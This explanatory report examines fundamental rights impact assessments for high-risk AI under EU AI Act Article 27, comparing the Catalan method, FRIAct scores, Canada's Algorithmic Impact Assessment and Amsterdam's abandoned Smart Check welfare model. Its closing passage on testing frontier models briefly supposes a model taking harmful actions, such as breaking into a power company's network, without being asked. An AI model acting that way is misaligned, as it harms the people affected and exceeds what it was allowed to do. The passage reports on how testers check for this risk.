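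Neither assessment is necessarily independent. Among the Act's listed high-risk uses, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, according to the Omnibus's recitals. The provider of a benefits or credit-scoring tool usually assesses its own product. The deployer then assesses its own use of the tool, and no third party has to review either assessment before the tool is used.

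The city also depends on the provider for much of what it needs to know. Point (d) refers to the information that the provider must supply with the system, including the instructions for use. If those instructions gave only the overall error rate, the city would have no reason to suspect that the tool did worse for one group. Under the recitals, deployers should also use other relevant information, so the city could run its own pilot or demand figures for each group in the purchase contract. A large city probably has the bargaining power to get those figures, but a small town may not.

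The Omnibus did little to improve this position. It spells out what a provider must give another company that turns its system into a high-risk one, including known failure modes and access for testing, but it does not give ordinary deployers a similar right. It does let deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act previously allowed only providers to do this. A city can now use such data, under strict safeguards, to check whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently, but it has no duty to do so.

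### Reusing a data protection assessment

Most systems under Article 27 handle personal data, so many deployers will also have to do a DPIA. The two documents overlap, but a DPIA starts from the processing of data and a FRIA from the use of the system. In the city's case, a DPIA might concentrate on who can open the applicants' files and how long the city keeps them, while the FRIA would also have to cover the effect on a family that loses its rent money.

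The original wording of Article 27, which Mishcon de Reya's page still carries, required the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to "complement" a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that already met some of the same obligations, but left unclear how much a deployer would have to repeat. The amended wording lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or include parts of it in the FRIA, but only for obligations the DPIA already meets. A DPIA therefore cannot simply replace the whole FRIA.

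Reusing a DPIA saves the deployer work, but any weaknesses in it can carry over into the FRIA. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, by CECU, a Spanish federation of consumer organisations, describes DPIAs as often minimal, unpublished and prepared without outside participation.

### The Commission's draft form

The Commission's AI Office, which has to write the assessment template, released a draft on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft's questions for deployers follow the six points of Article 27 in order. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) contributed to the draft. A draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers must do an assessment, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's.

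Anyone may comment on the draft form until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers who will be subject to Article 27 to try the draft on one of their systems, and gave them until 4 December 2026 to express interest. If too many apply, it will choose a mix of sectors, sizes and countries. Once the form is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will be available on the Commission's information platform for the Act.

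Because the form is compulsory, its wording will shape what most deployers think about. The AI Office has some freedom in drafting it, since Article 27 does not specify how detailed its questions should be. But the form's legal purpose is to help deployers meet their obligations in a simplified way, so it probably cannot create duties that are not in Article 27.

### The dispute over participation

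Critics of Article 27 want it to give the people affected by a system more influence. The recitals say only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate. CECU's paper, which draws on interviews with ten experts, objects to the lack of a binding duty to involve them, the narrow scope and the weak transparency. It warns that FRIAs could become a bureaucratic formality.

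CECU wants affected people to take part from the design or purchasing stage onwards. It distinguishes five levels of participation, from lowest to highest: informing people, consulting them, involving them, collaborating with them and empowering them. At the highest level, participants could reject a system outright. CECU also wants deployers to consider whether they could manage without AI, and to be ready to stop if the risks are unacceptable.

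Even a deployer that cares only about getting the assessment right has a strong reason to consult the people affected. Applicants for housing benefit know that they can lose a tenancy because of a six-week delay, which a software supplier may not know and a manager may underestimate. The deployer could learn this from a few conversations with a tenants' group. The case for giving those consulted a veto is weaker, because a panel of people whom the tool might wrongly flag would not speak for applicants who might get their money sooner because of it. An elected city council arguably has a better claim to weigh the two groups' interests.

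CECU cites SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, as a warning. CECU says SyRI relied on proxies for ethnicity and disproportionately targeted migrants and people on low incomes, before a ruling found it incompatible with the right to privacy. Article 27 might not have prevented this, because a ministry could have recorded the risks, notified the authority and carried on. Earlier consultation might have exposed the problem sooner, but only if the ministry had been willing to listen.

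*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote together with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, addresses this weakness. The guide, written mainly for public authorities, divides the assessment into five phases. Above all, it demands that a FRIA inform the decision to deploy and not merely justify it afterwards, and it calls the temptation to reduce the assessment to a checklist dangerous. In practice, the city should therefore do the assessment before it signs a contract. The Act requires it only before use, when the city may already have paid for the tool and trained its staff.

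The Act requires public authorities to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, most of which is open to the public, but banks and insurers have no such duty. CECU wants assessments published in full where possible, along with national registers of algorithms. Publishing some details, such as exactly what triggers a fraud investigation, could help people evade the system. That risk is a reason to withhold those details, but it hardly justifies keeping the whole assessment from borrowers.

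### The case for a common form

A simple standard form has advantages, some of which the critics accept. FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) found that many organisations that develop, sell or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights remains low. A small-town official who has never read the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights will probably do better with guided questions than with a blank page. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, welcomed the plan for a template but asked for meaningful public consultation on the draft and guidance on doing the assessment.

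Large companies can assess effects on fundamental rights without a ready-made template. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, describes how the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and academic researchers built their own questionnaire and scoring matrix and tried them on a lending case called LoanLens. Seven of the paper's ten authors are from the bank. A municipal housing office is unlikely to have similar capacity.

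If every bank and city designed its own method, the authorities would also find the results hard to compare. If they all answered the same questions, an authority that received 300 assessments could notice that a dozen towns had reported the same problem with the same supplier's tool, a pattern no single town could see.

CECU's own evidence partly supports the simpler approach. The pilot assessments it praises took place under optimal conditions, with expert facilitators and guided discussion. CECU also notes in its comparison of methods that the Dutch method needs a facilitator to avoid superficial answers. Few deployers will have a facilitator, so without a simple form many would probably produce a poor assessment.

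But CECU also found that closed questionnaires and a lack of critical reflection were recurring problems in existing assessments, so the form should not be so simple that people can complete it without thinking. Someone can tick a box labelled "discrimination considered" without looking at any data, but they would need data to answer which group the tool flags most often and how the deployer knows.

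The AI Office could treat participation in the same way, by including a question about whom the deployer consulted and what it changed as a result. A city could lawfully answer that it consulted nobody and changed nothing, but it would have to tell the authority so in writing, and an equality body could later find that record. The trials could show whether such questions have any effect. The most useful result to publish would be how many participants changed their plans or dropped a system after filling in the form.

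## The Catalan method for rating the risk to each right

In January 2025, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) published a method for rating the risks that deployers must describe under Article 27. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, developed it with a network of data protection officers, who oversee how their organisations handle personal data. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to four projects: a university platform that predicts which students will drop out, a company tool that ranks employees for vacancies, a tool that predicts how cancer patients will respond to treatment, and a voice assistant for older people who live alone.

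The method is voluntary, but deployers will need some way to decide what to write in the Commission's form, and the Catalan guide shows real teams rating risks.

### The three phases

In the planning and scoping phase, the assessors answer a questionnaire about the system, the rights it could affect, the controls already in place and the people they should involve. Their answers give them a list of rights at risk. If the system clearly poses no risk to anyone, the assessment stops there. Mantelero and colleagues expect assessors to add their own questions, because they think AI systems and their settings vary too much for any questionnaire to be complete.

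In the risk analysis phase, the assessors rate the impact on each right on the list. In risk management, they choose safeguards, estimate the risk that will remain, put the safeguards in place and monitor the system. They repeat the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable, and start again if the technology or its setting changes. The guide does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the deployer decides.

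### From four ratings to one

For each right, the assessors make four judgements on a scale from low to very high.

| Level | Probability of harm | Exposure | Gravity of the harm | Effort to overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely or very unlikely | Few or very few people | Minor | No real trouble, such as time spent correcting information |
| Medium | May occur | Some people | Significant | Some difficulty, such as extra costs or stress |
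| High | Highly probable | Most people | Serious | Serious difficulty, such as financial loss or worse health |
| Very high | Very likely | Almost everyone | Serious or even irreversible | Impossible to overcome, such as lasting illness or death |

Exposure is the share of people at risk among those on whom the deployer will use the system, not among the whole population. For the city's housing-benefit tool, it would be the share of applicants at risk, even if very few residents apply.

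The assessors then combine the ratings using three tables, called matrices. Probability and exposure give the likelihood, gravity and effort give the severity, and likelihood and severity together give the overall impact on that right. The guide shows the result of each combination by colour. These are the combinations that decided the ratings of the cancer tool:

| Matrix | Combination | Result |
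|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Low probability, very high exposure | Medium |
| Likelihood | Medium probability, very high exposure | High |
| Likelihood | High probability, very high exposure | Very high |
| Severity | Very high gravity, low effort | Medium |
| Severity | Very high gravity, medium effort | High |
| Severity | Very high gravity, high effort | Very high |
| Impact | Medium likelihood, medium severity | Medium |
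| Impact | High likelihood, high severity | High |
| Impact | Very high likelihood, high severity | Very high |

The matrices contain value judgements that are easy to miss. A very grave harm counts as only medium severity if people can easily overcome it, which seems reasonable. In the university case, a highly probable harm to a few students counted as only medium likelihood. This rating is harder to defend, since rights exist partly to protect small groups.

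### The cancer tool from start to finish

A group of hospitals and research centres wanted to spare cancer patients unnecessary treatment. Their tool would use medical images and patient records to predict a patient's response to a treatment, the side effects and the outlook for the next five years. The group planned to train it on data from 5,000 patients in ten European countries and then test it in health centres in Asia, Africa and South America.

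The assessors listed three rights: data protection, non-discrimination and health. They rated the risk to non-discrimination as the worst. Medical images can differ between ethnic groups, so a tool trained on European patients might be less accurate for others. The assessors rated the probability of this harm as high and the exposure as very high, because it could affect everyone in the groups concerned. They rated the gravity as very high, because these patients could get worse cancer treatment, and the effort as high, because the developers might have to retrain the tool. Likelihood and severity were therefore both very high, and so was the overall impact.

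As a safeguard, the assessors proposed adding training data from underrepresented groups. They estimated that this would reduce both the probability and the effort to low, which lowered the overall impact to medium.

For the right to health, they distinguished between patients in Europe and elsewhere, and between cancers where later check-ups could correct an error and cancers where that was not possible. They proposed telling doctors what kinds of error the tool makes, separating fast-growing cancers from slower ones, and reminding doctors that imaging equipment has its own error rate. For data protection, they proposed publishing how the developers obtained and processed the training data.

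| Right and scenario | Likelihood before → after | Severity before → after | Impact before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Medium → medium | Medium → low | Medium → medium |
| Non-discrimination | Very high → medium | Very high → medium | Very high → medium |
| Health: Europe, error correctable | High → medium | High → medium | High → medium |
| Health: Europe, error not correctable | High → medium | Very high → high | Very high → high |
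| Health: elsewhere, error correctable | Very high → high | High → medium | Very high → high |
| Health: elsewhere, error not correctable | Very high → high | Very high → high | Very high → high |

Three of the four health scenarios were still rated high risk after the safeguards. The published assessment ends there, without a second round or a decision on whether hospitals outside Europe should use the tool.

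The improvement in the discrimination rating is questionable. On the guide's scale, effort means how hard it is to overcome the harm people have suffered, but the assessors rated how hard it would be to fix the software. Better training data may prevent future errors, but it does not help a patient who has already had the wrong treatment. If the assessors had left the effort rating at high, severity would have stayed very high and the final impact would have been high instead of medium. The ratings after safeguards are also forecasts, since the assessors do not report testing the tool on a broader dataset.

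### Why each right keeps its own rating

In fields such as cybersecurity, assessors often combine several risks into one overall figure. Mantelero and colleagues reject this for rights, because the law treats each right separately and a small effect on one cannot make up for a large effect on another. In their view, a system with a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression does not have a medium impact overall. Suppose the city rated its benefits tool low on three rights and very high on non-discrimination. With the levels numbered 1 to 4, the average would be 1.75, slightly below medium, and a reader would not learn that the tool might cost families their rent money because of their nationality.

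Rights can still conflict, but the assessors weigh the competing interests after they have rated the risks. In the university case, they accepted some loss of privacy because the platform could help students complete their education. The privacy rating stayed the same, so readers can see what the students would give up and why.

Mantelero also prefers words to numbers. He told APDCAT in an interview that descriptive levels are typical in the field of fundamental rights, and that he chose four because people tend to pick the middle of a scale with three or five. There is a good case for using words, because nobody can say how much worse "high" is than "medium". Adding or multiplying the levels assumes distances between them that nobody has measured.

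However, the matrices still partly follow arithmetic. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 4, most of the likelihood and severity ratings in the use cases equal the average of the two inputs, rounded down. The main exception is that high combined with very high gives very high. The Catalan method therefore makes some of the same assumptions as a formula, but they are harder to see.

A court deciding whether a use is lawful would ask whether the deployer had a good enough reason to interfere with someone's right. Even a minor intrusion can be unlawful if it serves no purpose, so no rating, in words or numbers, can settle the question.

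### FRIAct and its numerical scores

FRIAct, the method by Cosentini and colleagues, also rates each right separately, but it does so with numbers. The assessors first answer a questionnaire on matters such as data quality, transparency and human oversight. Each answer has a risk level from 1 to 10, and the method averages these levels into a single questionnaire score. Some answers stop the assessment immediately, for example if nobody can override the system's decisions. For each right, the assessors then score the following factors from 1 to 10 and combine them:

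- Severity = (intensity of the harm + effort of remediation) / 2
- Probability = (likelihood of a harmful error + robustness) / 2
- Impact = severity × probability
- Final score = 0.3 × questionnaire score, rescaled to 100, + 0.7 × impact

A less accurate system gets a higher "robustness" score, despite the name. A system with 80% accuracy, for example, scores 2. The assessors use this factor only after deployment, so before then probability equals likelihood. A system passes if its final score for a right is below 50. From 50 up to 75, the developers must reduce or monitor the risk before they continue, and at 75 or above they cannot build the system as planned. Cosentini and colleagues admit that the weights and thresholds are arbitrary starting points.

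Their example, LoanLens, is a fictional bank system that combines a conventional credit score with a chatbot for the staff who decide on loans. For the right to human dignity, they gave a wrongly refused loan the maximum intensity of 10. They set the effort at 2 and the likelihood at 1, because staff make the final decision and can correct mistakes. Severity and impact were therefore both 6. The questionnaire score was 3.1, or 31 out of 100, which gives a final score of 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5. All nine rights they rated scored between 12.1 and 13.5, far below the limit.

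The formula's weights are meant to favour the part of the score specific to each right, but 9.3 of the 13.5 points for dignity come from the general questionnaire. The limit is also very lenient towards harms that are easy to remedy. Even if a harm of maximum intensity were "almost certain", which the method scores as a likelihood of 9, the dignity score would rise only to 47.1 and LoanLens would still pass.

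The inputs are a bigger problem than the formula. The bank requires its credit-scoring model to be at least 80% accurate, so the model could misclassify up to one applicant in five. A likelihood of 1 means that harmful errors happen only in exceptional conditions. For that to be true, staff would have to catch almost all of these mistakes, and the example provides no evidence that they would. Cosentini and colleagues also name women, foreigners and people with disabilities as possible victims of bias, but the nine rights they score do not include non-discrimination or data protection, which are both rated in all four Catalan use cases.

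An advantage of the numbers is that anyone can repeat the calculation, change an input and see how the result changes, which is how the problems with the formula come to light. After deployment, a bank can also replace its guess at accuracy with the measured figure and track small changes. The Catalan levels are too coarse to show such changes. For example, after adding safeguards to the voice assistant, its assessors had to note that the severity for some rights was still medium but lower than before.

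For a single assessment, the Catalan levels are probably the better choice, because a FRIAct score of 13.5 is more precise than the judgements behind it. But the Catalan method lacks FRIAct's clear rules for when a project must stop. APDCAT could adopt the answers that stop an assessment under FRIAct without adopting its arithmetic.

### How much depends on the assessor

Mantelero told APDCAT that the result will always depend on the skill and judgement of the expert who applies the model. The use cases support this, as they differ even in how they combine ratings, a step that should be mechanical. In the guide's Croatian edition, high likelihood and medium severity give a medium impact for the university platform but a high impact for the voice assistant. Low probability and very high exposure give medium likelihood for the cancer tool but low likelihood for the voice assistant. All the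 teams were supposed to use the same matrices, so some of these results must be mistakes, perhaps introduced in translation.

Assessors can also disagree about whom to count. The voice assistant might not understand people with speech problems, or people who speak neither Catalan nor Spanish well. Its assessors rated exposure as medium because such people are a limited share of the users. The cancer team had a similar problem but counted only the ethnic groups at risk, so it rated exposure as very high. If the voice assistant's assessors had counted the same way, they would have rated the impact on non-discrimination as very high instead of high.

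A more serious flaw is that the discrimination rating improved partly because the project excluded the people it might have discriminated against. The assessors proposed training the assistant to understand more people, but also restricting who could use it. Excluding people with language difficulties reduced the exposure to low, which helped lower the discrimination rating from high to medium, even though the assessors had identified unequal access as the harm.

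The company with the ranking tool rated the impact on all three of its listed rights as low before adding any new safeguards, because it took its existing controls into account. This is a sensible way to describe the current risk, but readers cannot compare the company's "before" ratings with those of a team that started with few controls. The company was also assessing its own tool, so a low rating could mean that the tool was safe or that the assessors were lenient.

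Measuring how much assessors differ would require two teams to rate the same system separately. It would also have to allow for chance agreement, since two teams choosing among four levels at random would agree a quarter of the time. Mantelero and colleagues report no such test. In each of their cases, an expert from the organisation drafted the assessment, discussed it with a specialist and then with the other participants, and revised it. This probably improved the ratings, but it produced only one agreed version. A workshop in Zagreb would have been a good opportunity for such a test since, according to the Polytechnic University of Turin's *How can we comply with the AI Act?*, it had more than seventy participants and applied the model to five Croatian cases.

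The wording of the scale makes disagreement more likely. A medium probability means only that the harm "may occur", and the guide gives no percentages to separate "highly probable" from "very likely". Ratings are therefore hard to disprove. If the city rated the probability of wrongly flagging eligible families as medium, almost any error rate would fit that rating, whereas testing could disprove a claim that the error rate is at most 3 in 100.

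### What the trials showed

Mantelero and colleagues conclude that assessors do not need a long checklist, and that people with the right background can complete a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. That is little time for a bank or a city, but such people are scarce. Mantelero thinks data protection officers are the most suitable and can do the job with training. The cancer team pointed out that these officers know data protection law but not necessarily the other rights, and that few organisations would have the resources to compare the law in every country where they might use a tool. The university team found residual risk one of the hardest things to estimate.

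The best evidence for the method is a change in the university platform's design. The platform was originally going to show predictions to students and teachers as well as tutors. During the assessment, the team removed the students' view because a red warning might cause stress or anxiety. They also limited teachers to class totals so that they would not unconsciously stigmatise weaker students. These changes came from discussing who could be hurt and how, and the team could probably have made them without a matrix. The trials do not show whether the ratings predict actual harm, because the guide does not report what happened once the systems were in use.

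In October 2026, APDCAT released free software that takes users through the method. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), users select the affected rights, enter four ratings for each and add safeguards, and the program then recalculates the residual risk. The software should prevent mistakes in reading the matrices, but APDCAT warns that the results still depend on what the organisation enters.

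*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers who apply for EU funding, provides one questionnaire for the researchers and another for the ethics reviewers who examine their projects. The note, published in May, is advice, not official EU guidance. If some reviewers rated a project before seeing the researchers' own ratings, the Commission could find out how often two informed readers reach the same result.

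## Assessments by governments in Canada and Amsterdam

Canadian federal departments have had to assess automated decision systems before using them since April 2020, more than seven years before the European duty begins. Departments answer a questionnaire that produces a single score, which determines how much outside review and human control a system needs. Amsterdam put Smart Check, a system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, through an unusually careful series of checks, but abandoned it in 2023 after a pilot on real applicants.

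### How Canada calculates the score

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration in Canada, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The current AIA, explained in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (what the department does to reduce the risk). A department answers them when it starts designing a system and again before putting it into use, and must publish the final result.

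The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers add up to a mitigation score of at most 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system on one of four levels.

Suppose a federal department wanted to use the housing-benefit tool from the earlier sections. The points in the last column are invented, but the maximums are real.

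| Risk area | Maximum | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 7 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 31 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 96 |

A raw score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the tool on Level III. The department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to get the deduction, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. At 61 points the tool stays on Level III, but one more point lowers the score to 96 × 0.85 = 81.6, or 48% of the maximum, which puts the tool on Level II.

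That one point makes a large difference to applicants. The table shows the main duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Notice | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | The system may decide | None |
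| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system | A human must decide | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and a published description of the system | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

At Level III, an official would have to make the final decision on every application. At Level II, the tool could refuse applicants by itself, and nobody senior would have to approve it first.

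The weights are also open to question, because data can contribute more points than the effects on people's rights, health and finances. A system with the maximum score for both its impact and its type of decision, but no points elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%, and be on Level II. No real system would score zero everywhere else, but the example shows that severe harm alone does not guarantee that a human makes the decision. The Catalan method avoids this problem by rating each right separately.

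Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it also means that a department that does not know whether its mistakes would be hard to reverse gets a lower risk score than one that has found that they would be.

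### Review without a veto

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, every system at Level II or above needs a peer review. The department chooses its own reviewers, who at Levels II and III can be university researchers, paid contractors or experts from another government body. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before using the system, though the directive lets it publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead.

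Even the highest score does not prohibit a system. A Level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval, but at lower levels the department that wants the system also decides whether to go ahead. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate, within the limits of Canada's financial administration law. The directive gives applicants no new right to have a decision cancelled because the assessment was poor or missing, although departments must tell them how to challenge the decision itself.

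In one published assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, which handles federal purchasing, the system had a raw score of 54. Its mitigation score of 37 was high enough, in that version of the tool, for a 15% deduction, which lowered the score to 46. The system was at Level II, so the department needed at least one outside expert or a journal article.

Another assessment in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that helps manage the workload of recalculating employment insurance claims. The model scored 30 points and was placed at Level I, which required no peer review and no notice to claimants. A similar model, which looks for claims where a recalculation would probably change the benefit, scored only 27 points but was placed at Level II, according to its own *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The departments probably used different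 versions of the questionnaire, so raw scores from different years cannot safely be compared. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that Treasury Board Secretariat officials call the questionnaire a work in progress. In late 2024 it still had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

### How many systems departments have assessed

Departments were slow to publish their assessments. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper's finding that only one had been published, by the Treasury Board itself. By April 2024 there were 18, according to Western News (2024). Departments must post their results on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, and they have continued to add assessments there, including one in November 2025 of a model for study permit extensions.

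These counts don't show how many departments broke the rules, because nobody outside government knew how many systems needed an assessment. The government itself may not have had a complete list. It compiled its first AI Register, published in November 2025, from sources such as published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The register lists 409 systems, but many of them make no decisions about people, so the difference between 409 and the earlier counts doesn't measure non-compliance.

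Departments' own accounts are more favourable. In IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), the immigration department reported that it had never been found in breach of the directive and had received a perfect score in a government management review. According to the same document, Canada's refugee board had done no assessments, though it may have had no system that needed one. In late 2024, officials proposed that the responsible executive in each department sign a report confirming compliance, and that the Treasury Board Secretariat publish a yearly summary (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024)). This proposal suggests that the Secretariat was not already checking every department.

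*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries in the register. It finds that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and that the entries included little about staff training, uncertainty in the results or how much discretion officials had. An applicant might learn that a department uses a scoring tool, but not whether the caseworker can ignore the score. The paper concludes that the register makes AI visible without making it easier to contest. Because its evidence comes only from the register's descriptions, some departments may have good safeguards that they didn't describe.

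### What the directive leaves out

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to simple rule-based software as well as AI, and to systems that only advise an official. The directive covers systems that flag transactions as possible fraud, and even small pilots if their results affect real people. A department therefore can't avoid an assessment by calling a system experimental or by having an employee give final approval.

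The directive's biggest gaps are in which organizations it covers. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It also exempts national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department changes them significantly. The directive doesn't cover provinces or cities, so a federal department would have to assess the housing-benefit tool, but a Canadian city would not.

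### The Dutch questionnaire and its trials

The Dutch government's method relies on discussion instead of a score. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) for the interior ministry in 2021. A team using it discusses four subjects: why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and technique it would use, how staff would act on the results, and which rights it could affect. For each right, the team discusses how serious the interference would be, whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, and whether a milder measure would be enough. This is closer to how a court would reason than the Canadian score or the Catalan matrices are.

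The Utrecht researchers later described 15 of these assessments at Dutch public bodies in *FRAIA in Action* (2024). Participants found it useful to bring together lawyers, data scientists and the staff who would use the system, often for the first time. But the discussions took a lot of time, and they worked best with an independent facilitator and while the team could still change the design. These findings are about the quality of the discussions and don't show whether the assessed systems later harmed fewer people.

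### Who does the work in ordinary organisations

Few organisations assess their systems under such good conditions. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) draws on interviews with 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries, held between February and April 2025. Most of them worked on data protection impact assessments or similar privacy reviews, which many organisations will use as the basis for their FRIAs.

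The interviewees disagreed about who should do the assessment. Some thought it was the data protection officer's job, while others insisted that the project's owner should write it and the officer should only review it. It often falls to one person. One consultant said that a single employee handles all data protection duties in 99% of cases, which is presumably an exaggeration. Fourteen interviewees used methods that they or their organisation had developed. Several said that the assessment tends to come late, when the system is already difficult to change.

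The people a system affects usually take no part in assessing it. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed involving them, 11 said this rarely or never happened, and only five said they did it themselves. The reasons included cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no point in involving them. Some organisations consulted their employee council instead, which makes sense for a staff monitoring tool but not for a welfare system.

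Twelve of the 26 interviewees had no explicit standard for judging whether an assessment was good enough. One pointed out that a template can make people fill in every box but can't ensure that what they write is true. Ten said that organisations don't publish their assessments, and one said that a completed assessment is usually put aside and forgotten. Interviewees also described projects that went ahead before the safeguards were finished.

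Wairimu and colleagues recruited interviewees through their professional networks and then through referrals, so the percentages don't represent the whole profession. But people who agree to an hour-long interview about impact assessments are probably more conscientious than average, which makes the results more worrying.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam avoided most of these failings. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the city's approach in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, based on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters access to its documents and test results.

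Caseworkers in Amsterdam had been deciding which welfare applications looked suspicious enough to send to an investigator. The city hoped that its Smart Check model would find more incorrect applications while investigating fewer honest people. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and its designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal where someone's family comes from. A human investigator would still examine every flagged application.

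The first bias test showed that leaving out nationality had not prevented bias. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

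To correct the model, the team gave less weight in training to past incorrect applications from people with a non-Western nationality, and more weight to those from people with a Western nationality. In the next test, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate. Comparing the rates of wrongful flags is only one way to measure fairness, and the section on bias audits explains why a system often can't satisfy every measure.

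The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project because its members feared discrimination and objected to treating everyone who asks for help as a possible fraudster. Correcting the training data could not resolve the second objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also thought the system had fundamental problems. The city went ahead with a pilot.

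In the 2023 pilot, Smart Check assessed real applications. The model's earlier bias reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The pilot also did not show that the model selected applications better than the caseworkers. The city stopped the project that November, after spending about €500,000 on it.

### Did the assessment work?

Arguably it did, since the city had said what the model needed to achieve, measured whether it achieved it, and stopped when it didn't. No regulator or court forced the city to stop. Organisations often find it hard to abandon a project after years of work, but Amsterdam abandoned this one before using the model on every applicant. Canada's directive would not have required the city to stop, because a high score only adds duties.

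The less favourable reading is that the checks before the pilot were wrong. The experts, the safeguards and the corrected bias test all suggested that the model was ready. If the city had only had to complete a document, as under Article 27, it could have recorded equal error rates in good faith and put Smart Check into full use. The problem appeared only after the city tried the model on people who needed money to live on.

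The second reading seems right about the paper assessment, and the first about the process as a whole. The test on old cases could show only how the model would have treated past applicants whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. New applicants were different, and nobody could have learned how much that mattered by answering the questionnaire more carefully. Chance may also have contributed to the reversal, since a short pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in each group. But being unable to tell whether the model was biased would give the city no better grounds for using it.

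This makes a pilot part of the assessment itself. A city could reduce the harm by first having the model score applications without showing anyone the results. It would still have to investigate some of the flagged applicants to find out which flags were wrong, and a random sample of the others to find cases the model had missed. Some honest people would therefore be investigated for the test, and the city should decide beforehand how many such investigations to allow and what result would end the pilot.

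The council's objection is harder to fit into either reading. Its members turned out to be right that the city should not use Smart Check, but the pilot didn't settle whether the city should start from trust, as they believed. They would still have disagreed with the city about that if Smart Check had passed. Stopping Smart Check also didn't settle the question of fairness, because the decisions went back to the caseworkers, whose own test had shown that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

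## Testing and reporting rules for the most capable models

No U.S. federal law requires AI companies to let anyone test a frontier model before release. Instead, the government invites companies to hand over their most capable models for up to 30 days, under a voluntary framework that officials finished in August 2026 and have not published. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have binding rules, but mostly require companies to explain how they manage risks and to report serious incidents.

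A housing-benefit tool has one use, so a city can assess it by asking whom that use might harm. Because people use frontier models for almost anything, testers concentrate on the worst things a model could help someone do, such as breaking into a power company's network, and on whether the model might do them without being asked.

### What the American order sets up

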